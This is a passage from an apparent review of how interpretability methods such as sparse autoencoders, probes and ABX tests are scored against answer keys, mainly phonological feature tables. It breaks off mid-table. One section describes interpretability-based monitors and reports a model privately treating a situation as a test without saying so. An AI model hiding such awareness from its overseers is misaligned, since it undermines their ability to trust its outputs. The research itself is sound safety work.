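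Chanin found a related gap by damaging an SAE instead of the language model. He shuffled the directions in its dictionary, so each latent was active at the same moments as before but had the wrong direction. The sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the explanation score stayed at 0.790. The score on RAVEL, which uses the directions to change the model's output, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. So explanation scores and sparse probing can support a claim about when a latent is active, but not about what its direction does in the network.

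Researchers who have correct labels also need untrained networks for comparison. Chrupała and colleagues could use phoneme labels to check that a probe's answers were correct, but they needed untrained copies of the network to see that training contributed little to the probe's accuracy.

Another check is to retrain the SAE and see whether the same latents come back. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with SAEs of about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights but shared just 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the representations, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

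Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement between SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs, though most features recurred either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable features were rarer and often responded to fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. The difference from Paulo and Belrose's 30% may come from the models, the dictionary sizes or the matching rules.

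Together, the unstable features filled roughly the same region of the space in every run, so they weren't pure noise. But each SAE divided that region along different axes. In speech, a researcher could check which division best fits the feature table, but text usually has no such table.

Similar benchmark scores do not mean similar features either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a version trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, one kind of SAE reconstructed the representations nearly as well as the full version, but only 29% of its features closely matched those of the full version. With 5 million tokens, only 2% did. In one pair of moderately similar features, the automatic description of one mentioned medical topics, while the description of the other mentioned mathematical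 expressions and code.

Recurrence across runs is useful evidence, but it cannot replace an answer key. A method that always splits a vowel into the same five pieces will produce all five in every run, even if that split is wrong.

### Domains where someone fixed the answer

Researchers who want a firmer standard can use a domain where someone has set the answer in advance. One option is an artificial dictionary like SynthSAEBench. Another is to build the mechanism into a network. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) consists of transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that carry out computations the researchers designed. Researchers can then test whether a method for tracing computations finds the one that was built in.

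Board games offer a standard that doesn't depend on interpreting text, because the rules determine where every piece stands after each move. A network trained on lists of chess or Othello moves is never shown these positions. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues used them, along with some simple strategic patterns, to score SAEs. As Heap and colleagues recount, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues think text may differ because its concepts are already sparse in the input. The word "serendipitous", for example, is rare and directly signals its concept. A knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, is a useful concept in chess, but no single move in the list identifies it.

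Phonology has something in common with both. Even a random network may pass on traces of voicing from the audio, as it does with words, but a network has to do more than pass on its input to treat the different d's of /di/ and /du/ alike.

| Domain | Who fixed the answer | Natural data? | What is known | Concepts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic dictionaries | The researchers who wrote the program | No | The features inside the representations themselves | 16,384 in SynthSAEBench |
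| Networks with a built-in circuit | The researchers who designed the circuit | Mostly not | The network's own mechanism, as far as it was built in | Usually a few variables per network |
| Board games | The rules of the game | Partly: people play them, but the rules are invented | The domain only | 768 pairings of piece and square in chess, plus tactics |
| Phonology | Linguists | Yes | The domain only | A few dozen phonemes per language; 21 features in PanPhon |
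| Syntax | Linguists, following a chosen theory | Yes | The domain only | Dozens of word classes and grammatical relations |
| Open-ended text | Nobody, except for some parts | Yes | Neither, except for some parts | No known limit; 113 datasets in sae-probes |

The column on what is known matters most for the argument about phonology. In SynthSAEBench, a program put feature 1,347 there, so an SAE with enough latents has missed something if it has nothing like that feature. PanPhon records that [m], [n] and [ŋ] are nasal, but this doesn't mean a network must represent nasality, let alone as a single direction. An SAE that found a separate feature for each consonant could be right about the network and still score badly against PanPhon.

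Makelov and colleagues object to both board games and tests based on labelled text because concepts that make sense to people "may not align with internal model computations". The objection applies to phonology too. They therefore chose attributes that earlier experiments had linked to the model's behaviour, then checked that editing those attributes changed its output. A speech researcher can likewise test interventions on a phonological feature before treating it as part of the network.

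Phonology offers natural data, since a speech model's representations come from training on real recordings, with whatever irregularities that brings. SynthSAEBench uses artificial vectors that suit SAEs by design, so an SAE that succeeds on it may still fail on a real network. Using both kinds of test makes sense, because a method that cannot find features in artificial vectors is hard to trust on speech.

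### Partial answer keys for text

Text, like phonology, has answer keys for checking what a network has learned. Lexicographers wrote dictionaries long before anyone trained a language model. Linguists have marked the grammatical structure of many thousands of sentences by hand, in collections called treebanks. Databases record which country a city is in and which languages people speak there, and RAVEL relies on such facts. We can check a claim that a latent represents French text about as firmly as a claim about nasality.

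Phonology also describes only part of what a speech recording contains. A recording also carries the speaker's identity and mood, the words, and the noise of the room. If a latent in a speech model responds to one person's voice, PanPhon has no feature to compare it with.

Phonology differs from other test domains in degree, most of all in coverage. A phoneme inventory is complete, whereas the 113 datasets in sae-probes can test only 113 labels, and a single SAE may have 131,000 latents. Most of those latents will match none of the labels, and nobody can tell whether the unmatched ones are mistakes or concepts that no dataset covers. Treebanks come closest to phonology, because their categories are also few and apply to whole sentences. But linguists disagree about how to analyse sentences, and a treebank follows one scheme.

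The gap is widest for the concepts that matter in AI safety. No database records when a language model represents that it is being tested, or that a statement it produced is false.

### Turning internal activity into text

This gap has practical consequences now that researchers use interpretability tools to monitor models. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* described how the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had moved from seeking a full account of a network's mechanisms to nearer-term safety work. The Google DeepMind team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss something. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors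 on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the language model under study learns to turn a representation into a written description, and a second copy learns to rebuild the representation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, but doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In principle, the pair could settle on wording that the second copy decodes perfectly but a human reader misunderstands.

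Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions in other ways, some of which use small answer keys. For instance, when a conversation indirectly reveals a user's occupation, a researcher can see whether the description mentions it. The team also used the tool to investigate a model that other researchers had trained to misbehave, so the right diagnosis was known. The descriptions became more informative as training went on, and automated investigators did better with the tool than without it.

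A harder case came up when they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although its output didn't mention this. They looked for supporting evidence by using other interpretability techniques and changing the prompt. Agreement between methods makes the reading more credible, but methods that share an assumption can also share an error. Researchers need some judgement of this kind even with the simpler tools that read single concepts out of a representation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one of these tools partly by filtering spurious words from its results. A researcher could look up which readings of a vowel are spurious, but would have to use judgement for readings of a model's unstated view of its situation.

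## How reliable is the phonological description itself?

PanPhon and PHOIBLE record decisions that linguists made, and linguists disagree about some of those decisions. The tables are independent of networks such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT because nobody built them to suit those networks. It is harder to say whether experts have also validated the tables, because the evidence is different for the phoneme inventories, the labels on recordings, and the features.

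### One language, several inventories

Linguists still cite Yuen Ren Chao's 1934 argument that the same phonetic facts can support more than one phonemic analysis. According to *Re-evaluating Phoneme Frequencies*, a study of Australian languages, two linguists with identical data may arrive at different phonemes without either making an error, because an analysis involves many criteria, which they may apply differently.

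The vowel of "my" glides from something like [a] to something like [i]. One linguist may count the whole glide as a single phoneme, while another may treat it as /a/ followed by /j/, the consonant at the start of "yes", which English needs anyway. The minimal pair "my" and "me" shows that the two words differ, but not whether the glide is one phoneme or two. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) lists other decisions of this kind that linguists have to make: whether length belongs to the vowel or to the syllable, whether the weak vowels of unstressed syllables are phonemes in their own right, and how many degrees of vowel height to recognise.

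Phoneme inventories for the same language can differ a lot. PHOIBLE has five for Kabardian, a language of the Caucasus, ranging from 51 to 63 phonemes. Its editors attribute such differences mainly to linguists describing different speakers, places or times, so some of the disagreement reflects real variation. Some may only be notation. Three of the five inventories list an aspirated /pʰ/ where the other two list a plain /p/. PanPhon assigns these symbols different feature values, so the choice of inventory affects the features even if all five linguists heard much the same sound.

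*Variation in phoneme inventories* (Anderson, Tresoldi and colleagues, 2023) compared nine popular collections of phoneme inventories. It found that inventories supposedly representing the same language variety differed considerably in size and choice of symbols. Some differences followed from how the compilers designed each collection, but much of the variation was unsystematic, so researchers can't correct for it with a simple rule.

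Having several inventories to choose from can also make the check less independent. *IPA-CHILDES & G2P+* (2025) describes software that converts ordinary spelling into phonemes. Where PHOIBLE offered several inventories for a language, the software's developers chose the one whose numbers of consonants, vowels and diphthongs best matched the software's output. That is a reasonable way to tidy up a tool's symbols, but an interpretability researcher who chose the inventory closest to a network's own groupings would be using the network's results to choose the standard for judging them.

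Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much the choice matters for vowels. They placed each vowel on a plane using its first two formants, which are resonances of the vocal tract. For each pair of vowels in a language, they measured the distance on this plane and the distance between the network's average vectors for the two vowels. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, so it equals 1 if both sets rank the pairs in the same order. Across fifteen languages, the median score was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for standard acoustic measurements that involve no learning, and 0.50 for networks with random weights.

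They then changed the English inventory from the 28 vowel categories that an automatic labelling program distinguishes to 12 based on a standard list for comparing English accents. Scores rose by 0.08 on average, but by 0.12 for the six weakest representations and only 0.03 for the six strongest. As a result, the lead of one strong self-supervised model over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224, although the networks and recordings had not changed.

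The choice of vowels mattered even more. If two analysts each picked five of the 28 English categories at random and measured the gap between the same two representations, their answers would differ by 0.146 on average, while the gap itself is only about 0.055. With 14 categories, two random selections ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for five categories). A broad ranking of models is therefore fairly reliable for a language with many vowels, but much less so for Spanish, which has five.

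### Labels on recordings

Someone also has to decide which sound each stretch of a recording contains. TIMIT's phoneticians corrected the boundaries by hand, but a finished transcription doesn't show how often a second transcriber would have chosen another label. Pitt and colleagues measured this in 2005 for the Buckeye corpus of conversational American English. Trained transcribers who labelled the same speech independently agreed on about 80% of the phone labels.

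This limits the score that any network can reach. Suppose each transcriber is right with probability p, and they err independently and rarely make the same mistake. Then two transcribers agree about p² of the time, so 80% agreement gives p ≈ 0.89. A probe that identified every phone correctly would still be marked wrong about 11% of the time when scored against one transcriber's labels. TIMIT's speakers read prepared sentences, which should be easier to transcribe than conversation, so its limit is probably higher.

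For larger collections, researchers mostly use a forced aligner, a program that takes a recording and its text and works out where each phone begins and ends. Khaous and Wisniewski used one for all fifteen languages. The aligner is itself a trained model, so its labels are less independent of machine learning than a phonetician's. However, it was not one of the models they tested, and its mistakes affect all the tested models alike. An aligner is also normally limited to the pronunciations in a dictionary. If the dictionary has only the standard pronunciation of "input", the aligner will label an n even when the speaker said "imput". A TIMIT transcriber would have written m.

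Researchers also often discard very short labelled vowels because formants are hard to measure in them, but there is no agreed minimum length. Khaous and Wisniewski varied the minimum from 0 to 100 milliseconds. In Polish, the one language where simple acoustic measurements beat the trained models, the models' deficit changed from 0.047 to 0.002. They also ranked the languages by the gap between the models and the acoustic measurements, and the rankings with no minimum and with a 100-millisecond minimum had a correlation of only 0.51. So a claim that a model represents one language's vowels better than another's may depend on an unreported cut-off. A minimum length can also remove the vowels a researcher wants to study, such as the strongly reduced unstressed vowels that led Khaous and Wisniewski to include Russian.

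### Rival feature systems

Features are further from direct observation than phones. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2007) explain that phonologists don't know the set of features in advance but infer it from the natural classes they find in real languages. *Radical substance-free phonology and feature learning* recounts that feature theory has changed many times since 1952.

The main systems disagree even about [p], [t] and [k]. [p] is a labial consonant, [t] a coronal, and [k] a dorsal, made with the back of the tongue. Jakobson, Fant and Halle's *Preliminaries to Speech Analysis* (1952) groups labials with dorsals as "grave", because both have relatively strong low frequencies, and labials with many coronals as "diffuse". Chomsky and Halle reached similar groupings through articulation. Their feature "anterior" covers sounds made towards the front of the mouth, including labials,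 and they mark labials and dorsals alike as − for "coronal".

Later phonologists arranged the features in a tree, an approach called feature geometry. One such system, Unified Feature Theory, makes labial, coronal and dorsal branches of a single place node. These features have no minus values, so the theory can't define a class as "everything that isn't coronal". Some versions add a "lingual" node above coronal and dorsal, since speakers make both with the tongue. A branch can hang from only one node, so a tree with a lingual node can't also have a node that joins dorsals with labials.

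Mielke (2008), in *The Emergence of Distinctive Features*, checked these predictions against the sound patterns of several hundred languages. He counted the classes that contain consonants from two of the three groups and leave out the third:

| Pair of groups | *Preliminaries* (acoustic) | Chomsky and Halle (articulatory) | Unified Feature Theory with lingual node (tree) | Classes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
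| Labials and coronals | Predicted | Predicted | Not predicted | 127 |
| Coronals and dorsals | Not predicted | Not predicted | Predicted | 132 |
| Labials and dorsals | Predicted | Predicted | Not predicted | 101 |

All three pairs are common, and no system predicts all of them. If an SAE latent responded to [t] and [k] but not to [p], a researcher using the tree would consider [t] and [k] a natural class, but one using *Preliminaries* would not.

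Two-valued features also fit some properties badly, most clearly vowel height. The features "high" and "low" give three heights (high, low, and neither), but Yoruba has four. Unified Feature Theory divides openness into as many steps as the language needs, which oddly gives /a/ different features in Yoruba and in Japanese, which has three heights. The first formant varies continuously, so a network that represented height as a smooth scale would follow the acoustics closely, and a probe for the value + of "high" would merely cut that scale at some point.

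A phonological description may also include more features than the language uses. *Contrastive Hierarchy Theory and the Nature of Features* (2021) sets out the hypothesis that a language's phonology operates only on the features needed to tell its phonemes apart. For the consonants of Central Rotokas, that would be three features, but PanPhon fills in 21 feature columns for each consonant. Those values may all describe the phones accurately, but if the hypothesis is right, most of them play no part in the sound system of Rotokas, and a network trained on the language would be unlikely to organise its representations around them.

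The people who compile feature tables also have practical aims. PHOIBLE's developers designed their features so that any two phonemes with different symbols have different values, and they warn that the features may change as they add languages. *Generating Feature Vectors from Phonetic Transcriptions in Cross-Linguistic Data Formats* (2024) reports that another system gives every sound its own row of values in 2,376 of 2,905 language varieties (81.8%). In each of the other varieties, at least two sounds have identical rows, so a test based on the table cannot show whether a network separates them.

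### How many sound patterns do the features describe?

Mielke's survey provides the best overall test of feature systems. He collected what he calls phonologically active classes, which are sets of sounds that undergo a change together or trigger one, such as the English stops that speakers aspirate at the start of a word. He counted each set once per language, however many patterns it took part in, and found 6,077 classes in a sample of 561 languages. For each class, he checked whether a combination of feature values picks out exactly those sounds in the language. For comparison, he ran the same check on a random set of the same size from the same language.

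| Feature system | Active classes it can describe | Random sets it can describe |
|---|---|---|
| *Preliminaries* | 59.9% | 5.7% |
| Chomsky and Halle | 71.0% | 7.9% |
| Unified Feature Theory | 63.7% | 4.6% |

At least one of the three systems could describe 75.4% of the active classes. None of them could describe the remaining 1,498.

Some phonological patterns involve sets of sounds that the usual features can't describe. In Kolami, a language of India, one group of nouns forms the plural with -ul or -l. Nouns ending in [p], [k], [s], [m] or a dental [t] take -ul, as in "kis" (fire) and "kisul", while those ending in [r], [l] or a dental [n] take -l. Kolami speakers learn this pattern even though no combination of the usual features covers the first set, because any combination that excludes the dental [n] along with [r] and [l] also excludes the dental [t].

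A phonologist could account for such cases with "either/or" descriptions, which join two or three classes into one. But these descriptions explain very little. Mielke found that each system could describe 49% to 60% of the random sets by joining at most three classes.

Random sets of sounds in the survey rarely fit a feature description, so when a network's grouping fits one exactly, the match is seldom luck. A mismatch is weaker evidence that the network is wrong, because real languages also group sounds in ways that the features miss about a quarter of the time or more. A researcher who finds an unexplained grouping in a network should at least look for it among the language's sound patterns before calling it an error. The comparison with random sets also makes the features look somewhat better than they are, because it ignores how alike the sounds are. Mielke argues that phonetic similarity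 produces most natural classes, and that the features are later summaries of it.

### Are features innate or learned?

Chomsky and Halle proposed that features are innate, which would mean there is a single universal list for phonologists to find. Mielke argues instead that learners form features from the groups of sounds they encounter, and that these groups arise from language change and from speakers extending patterns to similar sounds. A fixed list should have produced a visible boundary between frequent and rare classes, but Mielke finds a gradual transition in his data. Some classes that are unnatural under a given theory occur more often than most of the natural ones.

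Defenders of innate features can attribute the odd classes to historical accident, or to two natural classes that happen to undergo the same change. Mielke tested the second explanation, which predicts that the most frequent odd classes consist of parts that are frequent on their own, and found that most do not. In *Preliminaries*, for instance, the ordinary class of all consonants requires an either/or description because that system treats glides such as [j] differently from other consonants. The parts of that description rarely occur as classes on their own, so their joint appearance is unlikely to be a coincidence.

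Boersma, Chládková and Benders (2022), in *Phonological features emerge substance-freely from the phonetics and the morphology*, asked how a learner could acquire features without starting with any. They trained a small neural network on a toy language of five one-vowel words: [a] "grain", [e] "egg", [i] "eggs", [o] "goat" and [u] "goats". The network has one group of nodes for sound, which register the frequencies of the two formants, and another for meaning, which register "egg", "goat", singular and plural. The nodes in a layer between these groups have no assigned role. The connections run in both directions, so the trained network can go from sound to meaning or from meaning to sound.

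Boersma and colleagues then looked for features in the middle layer, meaning patterns of activity that two or more words share. When the network learned from sound alone, three appeared. When it learned from meaning alone, four appeared. With both, there were five, and the two that had support from sound and meaning were the strongest. The design of the toy language shows what they must be:

| Vowels that share the feature | What they have in common |
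|---|---|
| [e] and [o] | The same first formant; both words are singular |
| [i] and [u] | The same first formant; both words are plural |
| [a] and [u] | The first formant of [a] has the same frequency as the second formant of [u] |
| [e] and [i] | Both words are about eggs |
| [o] and [u] | Both words are about goats |

The first two correspond to vowel height, a familiar phonological feature. The third comes from a coincidence that Boersma and colleagues deliberately built into the language. The last is a problem for anyone scoring a network against a table. A table that marks [o] and [u] as back vowels and the other three as not back would give the "goat" feature a perfect score for backness, even though the feature came entirely from the meanings of the words.

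Boersma and colleagues regard their result as support for learned features that have no built-in link to sound, partly because nobody has offered a comparable learning procedure for the alternatives. This support is modest, since someone may still find one. The simulated child's task is also easy, with only five words and a correct analysis of every meaning from the start. But the simulation shows that a network can form feature-like groupings without being given a list of features, and that word structure can affect which groupings it forms.

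If features are innate in humans, one table could be a correct answer key for every language, but there would be no particular reason to expect a speech model to match it, since a network inherits nothing from human biology. Failing to find a feature in the network would then tell us little about the method used to look for it. If learners instead form features from what they hear, phonology is a more plausible standard for networks, because we have good reason to expect a network trained on similar speech to form similar features. But a universal table would then list only the usual outcomes, and networks trained on different languages, or with different information about words, could reasonably end up with different features.

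### Evidence from listeners, brains and muscles

Both sides accept that features such as nasality and voicing correspond to something real, and evidence from outside phonology supports this. In 1955 Miller and Nicely played English consonants to listeners through noise and recorded which ones they mistook for which. The mistakes followed the features, in that listeners could often still hear whether a consonant was nasal or voiced when they could no longer tell where in the mouth the speaker had made it.

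Mielke ranks the features in this experiment and three later ones by how much information about each reached the listeners. Nasality came first in three of the four experiments and eighth in the other. Voicing ranked between second and fifth. He also reports that features that are easier to hear tend to define more active classes, once he corrects for how many sounds in a language have each feature value. Perception therefore supports some features much better than others. In Miller and Nicely's data, place of articulation ranked last of five, and place is also where the feature systems disagree most.

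Mesgarani and colleagues found a related pattern in the brain in 2014. They recorded from electrodes on the surface of the auditory cortex while patients listened to sentences. A typical recording site responded to a group of phonemes, such as stops or fricatives, rather than to just one. The groups followed manner of articulation more than place. One objection to both studies is that the researchers described their data with features they already had, so a rival system with similar groups might have fitted equally well. This objection affects the fine details of a feature table more than the broad distinctions, which nearly every system shares in some form.

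Measurements of the mouth depend less on phonological theory. Phoneticians can glue small sensors to a speaker's tongue and lips and record their positions many times a second. These coordinates are recorded before anyone decides what counts as "high" or "coronal". In *Comparison of sEMG Encoding Accuracy Across Speech Modes*, Le, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a description of this kind with phoneme labels. They placed eight electrodes on the lower face and neck of 24 people and recorded the electrical activity of the muscles. Each person spoke 50 TIMIT sentences aloud, mouthed them without voice, and said them "subvocally", trying to speak with the vocal tract closed.

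They then tried to predict the strength of the muscle signal from each of two descriptions of the speech. The articulatory description gives the positions of the lips, jaw and tongue as 12 continuous numbers, plus pitch and loudness for speech aloud. The phonemic description gives only a label for each moment, either one of 39 phonemes or silence. Both predictions used a linear model with access to the description up to 300 milliseconds before and after each moment. The articulatory description gave better predictions on nearly all electrodes and in all three ways of speaking. On another team's recordings of a single speaker, the advantage was small. For speech aloud, the correlation with the real signal rose from 0.443 with the phonemic description to 0.455 with the articulatory one.

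To find out how far the two descriptions overlap, Le and colleagues also fitted a model with both and compared the share of variance that each model explains:

unique to articulation = both together − phonemes alone

unique to phonemes = both together − articulation alone

The phoneme and articulatory descriptions mostly explained the same things. Phonemes added very little of their own, and articulation added clearly more. So a sequence of phoneme labels captures much of what the muscles do, even though it leaves out how the tongue and lips move within each sound.

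The comparison is less direct than it may appear. Le and colleagues used a program to infer the positions of the tongue and lips from the audio instead of measuring them, so the program's errors carry over into the articulatory description. They also analyzed overlap in speech spoken aloud, for which the articulatory description includes pitch and loudness, and these may account for some of its extra success. Finally, they used phoneme labels without features, so [p] was as unrelated to [b] as to [i]. The study therefore shows that movements predict muscle activity better than bare labels do, but not whether they predict it better than a feature table like PanPhon.

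### From the firmest part to the most disputed

Some parts of the phonological description deserve much more trust than others. From firmest to most disputed, they are:

1. **Physical measurements.** When Khaous and Wisniewski divided each language's recordings into two halves and measured the distances between vowels in both, the reliability was between 0.968 and 1. They warn that a program which makes the same mistake every time would also look reliable. Measurements also cover only some of the properties in a feature table.
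2. **Single contrasts with minimal pairs.** Any analysis of English has to keep "pit" apart from "bit", whatever it says about diphthongs.
3. **Labels on recordings.** Trained transcribers usually agree, but often enough they don't, and researchers can estimate how much this lowers a score.
4. **Complete inventories.** Linguists can defend different lists for the same language, and the published collections differ in ways that nobody can fully predict.
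5. **The feature system.** Phonologists disagree about which features exist, how many values they have, how they relate to one another, and whether one set serves all languages. Voicing and nasality are the least controversial members of any list.

Even with voicing, however, a score can depend on the system. Suppose an SAE latent is active during the eight English consonants [b d ɡ v ð z ʒ dʒ] and silent during the other sixteen. PanPhon marks these eight as voiced, but it also marks [m n ŋ l r w j] as voiced, since the vocal folds vibrate during them too. The latent has therefore found 8 of 15 voiced consonants. If every consonant counts equally, its F1 score, which combines the share of active sounds that are correct (8 of 8) with the share of correct sounds that are active (8 of 15), is

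2 × 1 × 0.533 / (1 + 0.533) ≈ 0.70

Mielke describes a different analysis, proposed by Rice and Avery. In sounds like [m] and [l], the vocal folds vibrate spontaneously, and many sound patterns that involve voicing ignore these sounds. Rice and Avery therefore gave them a separate feature, "sonorant voice", and reserved "voice" for consonants like [b] and [z]. Under their system, the same latent scores a perfect 1.

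A researcher who used only PanPhon, as Choi and colleagues did, could still recognise the latent by combining two features, +voice and −sonorant. But the 21 features allow up to 840 such pairs of values, compared with 42 single values, so a latent would be much more likely to match some pair by chance.

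## How is a claim scored, and can the score expose a weak method?

A researcher scores a claim by measuring how closely the network's internal activity matches the labels in a feature table. The score is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the score the same procedure gives for a network that has learned nothing about speech.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are made up. A recording has 1,000 frames (steps of 20 milliseconds). Of these, 100 fall within nasal consonants. An SAE latent fires (takes a value above zero) on 90 frames, and 80 of those are nasal. Precision is the share of firings that are right, and recall is the share of nasal frames on which the latent fires:

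precision = 80 / 90 ≈ 0.89

recall = 80 / 100 = 0.80

F1 combines the two and is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.84

Accuracy would be misleading here. The latent is wrong on 30 frames (10 false firings and 20 misses), which makes it 97% accurate, but a latent that never fired would still be 90% accurate, with an F1 of 0. A latent that fired on every frame would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.18.

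Now suppose the researcher trains a probe to detect nasality. Someone who always answers "not nasal" is wrong on 10% of the frames, and this is the majority baseline. Relative error reduction (RER) is the share of that error which the probe removes:

RER = (baseline error − probe error) / baseline error

If the probe is wrong on 3% of frames, its RER is (0.10 − 0.03) / 0.10 = 0.70. The researcher then gives the same network random weights, trains a new probe on it, and finds an error of 5%, for an RER of 0.50. Training therefore accounts for only 0.20 of the 0.70. The rest comes from the sound itself and the network's architecture, which together let even an untrained network partly separate nasals from other sounds.

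Subtracting one RER from the other is a convention, and a reasonable alternative is to measure the share of the untrained network's error that training removes. The untrained network has an error of 5%, and training removes two of those five points, or 40%. This figure is more favorable to the network because it leaves out the easy part of the task. A reader can calculate either figure from the two error rates, but not from the 0.70 alone.

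The gap between trained and untrained networks can be large in real speech models. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024) used probes to tell l from r in words from TIMIT. The probes were right 90% to 99% of the time on trained networks and 62% to 71% on untrained ones. If the two sounds were equally common, the RER was 0.80 to 0.98 for trained networks and 0.24 to 0.42 for untrained ones.

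### Scores based on distance

A probe has its own weights, so it can compensate for weaknesses in a representation. For example, a trained classifier can correct badly scaled or noisy dimensions (Chaabouni, Dunbar and colleagues, 2017, *Learning weakly supervised multimodal phoneme embeddings*). Some scores avoid this by measuring only the distances between the network's vectors.

One is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience. Like Khaous and Wisniewski's comparison of vowel distances, it correlates two measurements made on the same pairs, here the similarity of the network's vectors and the similarity of the phonological descriptions. For whole utterances, Chrupała and colleagues define phonological similarity by counting edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one phoneme:

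similarity(a, b) = 1 − (edits needed to turn a into b) / (length of the longer one)

"Pit" and "bit" differ by one replacement out of three phonemes, so their similarity is 0.67. "Pit" and "spit" differ by one insertion, and the longer word has four phonemes, so their similarity is 0.75. This measure ignores features. Replacing /p/ with /b/ lowers the similarity as much as replacing it with /i/, so a network gets no credit for placing [p] near [b].

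Another is the ABX test, modelled on experiments with human listeners. It uses three recordings, of which A and X belong to the same category and B to a different one. A might be "bag", B "beg", and X another "bag". The representation passes if X is closer to A than to B:

ABX score = share of triples with d(A, X) < d(B, X), counting ties as half

Researchers usually report the error rate, which is 1 minus this score, so chance is 50% and perfect separation is 0%. *fastabx* (Poli, Chemla and Dupoux, 2025) describes software for building such tests. The researcher specifies which property separates A from B, which properties all three recordings share, and which property differs only in X. In a standard test, A and B differ in their middle phoneme, while the phonemes on either side stay the same. Since recordings differ in length, the software stretches them into alignment before measuring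 the distance.

The test becomes harder if A and B come from one speaker and X from another, because a representation dominated by the speaker's voice will place X far from both. Chaabouni and colleagues ran both versions on French. The error rose from 16.7% with one speaker to 26.1% with two for standard acoustic measurements, but only from 8.8% to 11.4% for a network they had trained on pairs of words.

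Poli and colleagues also checked the score itself by testing HuBERT and WavLM before and after Spin, an extra round of training that makes representations depend less on who is speaking. When the categories to separate were speakers instead of phonemes, the error went up after Spin, as it should. They also found that an earlier implementation of the score, used in a 2021 speech challenge, always dropped the last frame of the representations. A frame is a small part of a long vowel but most of the 26-millisecond release of the [d] in "dark".

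### Are the differences parallel?

A network can pass the ABX test on every pair of sounds without having any features. The imaginary network with a separate slot for each phone would pass perfectly. To find out whether [b] differs from [p] as [d] differs from [t], researchers compare the differences themselves. Dunbar, Synnaeve and Dupoux, in *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Featural Representations*, proposed a way to do this:

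1. List pairs of phones that differ mainly in one feature. For voicing in English, they used [b]–[p], [d]–[t], [ɡ]–[k], [v]–[f], [z]–[s] and [ʒ]–[ʃ].
2. Subtract the vectors in each pair to get a difference vector, such as x = [b] − [p] and y = [d] − [t].
3. Measure how parallel two difference vectors are by the absolute cosine of the angle between them, |x · y| / (‖x‖ ‖y‖). This is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones.
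4. Do this for pairs of differences in the same feature, and for pairs in which one difference is in voicing and the other in something else, such as [t] − [p].

The score is the probability that a randomly chosen same-feature pair is more parallel than a randomly chosen mixed pair. A score of 1 means the feature has a consistent direction compared with other features, and 0.5 is chance. The network with one slot per phone can't do better than 0.5, because its [b] − [p] and [d] − [t] differences are perpendicular.

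Dunbar and colleagues tested the score on several descriptions of English consonants, chosen so that a phonetician could roughly predict the strengths of each description. Averaged sound spectra did very well on voicing and manner of articulation, but poorly on place. Ultrasound images of the mouth, combined with measurements of airflow and the vocal folds, did very well on place and voicing, but poorly on manner. This is good evidence that the score measures something real, though it is imprecise. With only three pairs for nasality, a score can fall below 0.5 by chance. Few pairs differ in just one respect, either. For example, [f] − [p] is supposed to match [s] − [t], but [f] also differs from [p] because it involves the teeth.

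Choi and colleagues computed sums such as [d] − [t] + [p], which test for the same kind of structure one set of four phones at a time.

Chaabouni and colleagues used both ABX and parallelism, and the two scores favoured different networks. Using videos of 16 French speakers reading sentences, they trained one network on the sound alone and others that also received images of the lips. In ABX tests, the sound-only network made fewer errors overall than the one that always received sound and lips together (11.4% against 13.0% across speakers), but the latter had the highest average parallelism. The clearest example is voicing, which can't be seen on the lips. The sound-only network was the most accurate at telling voiced sounds from voiceless ones, yet a representation that included the lips had a more consistent direction for voicing.

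ABX tests only whether information is present, so ranking networks by ABX doesn't show which one has learned features. Parallelism tests how that information is structured, but neither measure tests whether the network uses it.

### A test of the methods

Chrupała and colleagues ran the clearest comparison so far of analysis methods against known phonology. By 2020 several groups had published probe results on phonemes in speech networks, but none of the probe studies Chrupała's team reviewed had reported scores for an untrained copy of the network.

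They chose three networks. The first is a transformer that recognises speech and gets only 5.7% of words wrong even on harder recordings. The second is a recurrent network that matches spoken captions to pictures. The third is a recurrent speech recogniser that they built to resemble the picture-matching network as closely as possible, although this made it less accurate (it gets 24.4% of words wrong). It shares a task with the transformer and most of its architecture with the picture-matching network, so it helps to separate the effects of task and architecture.

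They applied probes and RSA to each network, both to single frames and to whole utterances. For a single frame, the probe names the phoneme, and RSA counts two frames as similar only if they have the same phoneme label. For an utterance, they average the vectors over time. The probe then predicts which phonemes occur anywhere in the utterance, and RSA uses the edit-based similarity. The table shows where the trained and untrained copies got clearly different scores:

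| Method | Transformer | Both recurrent networks |
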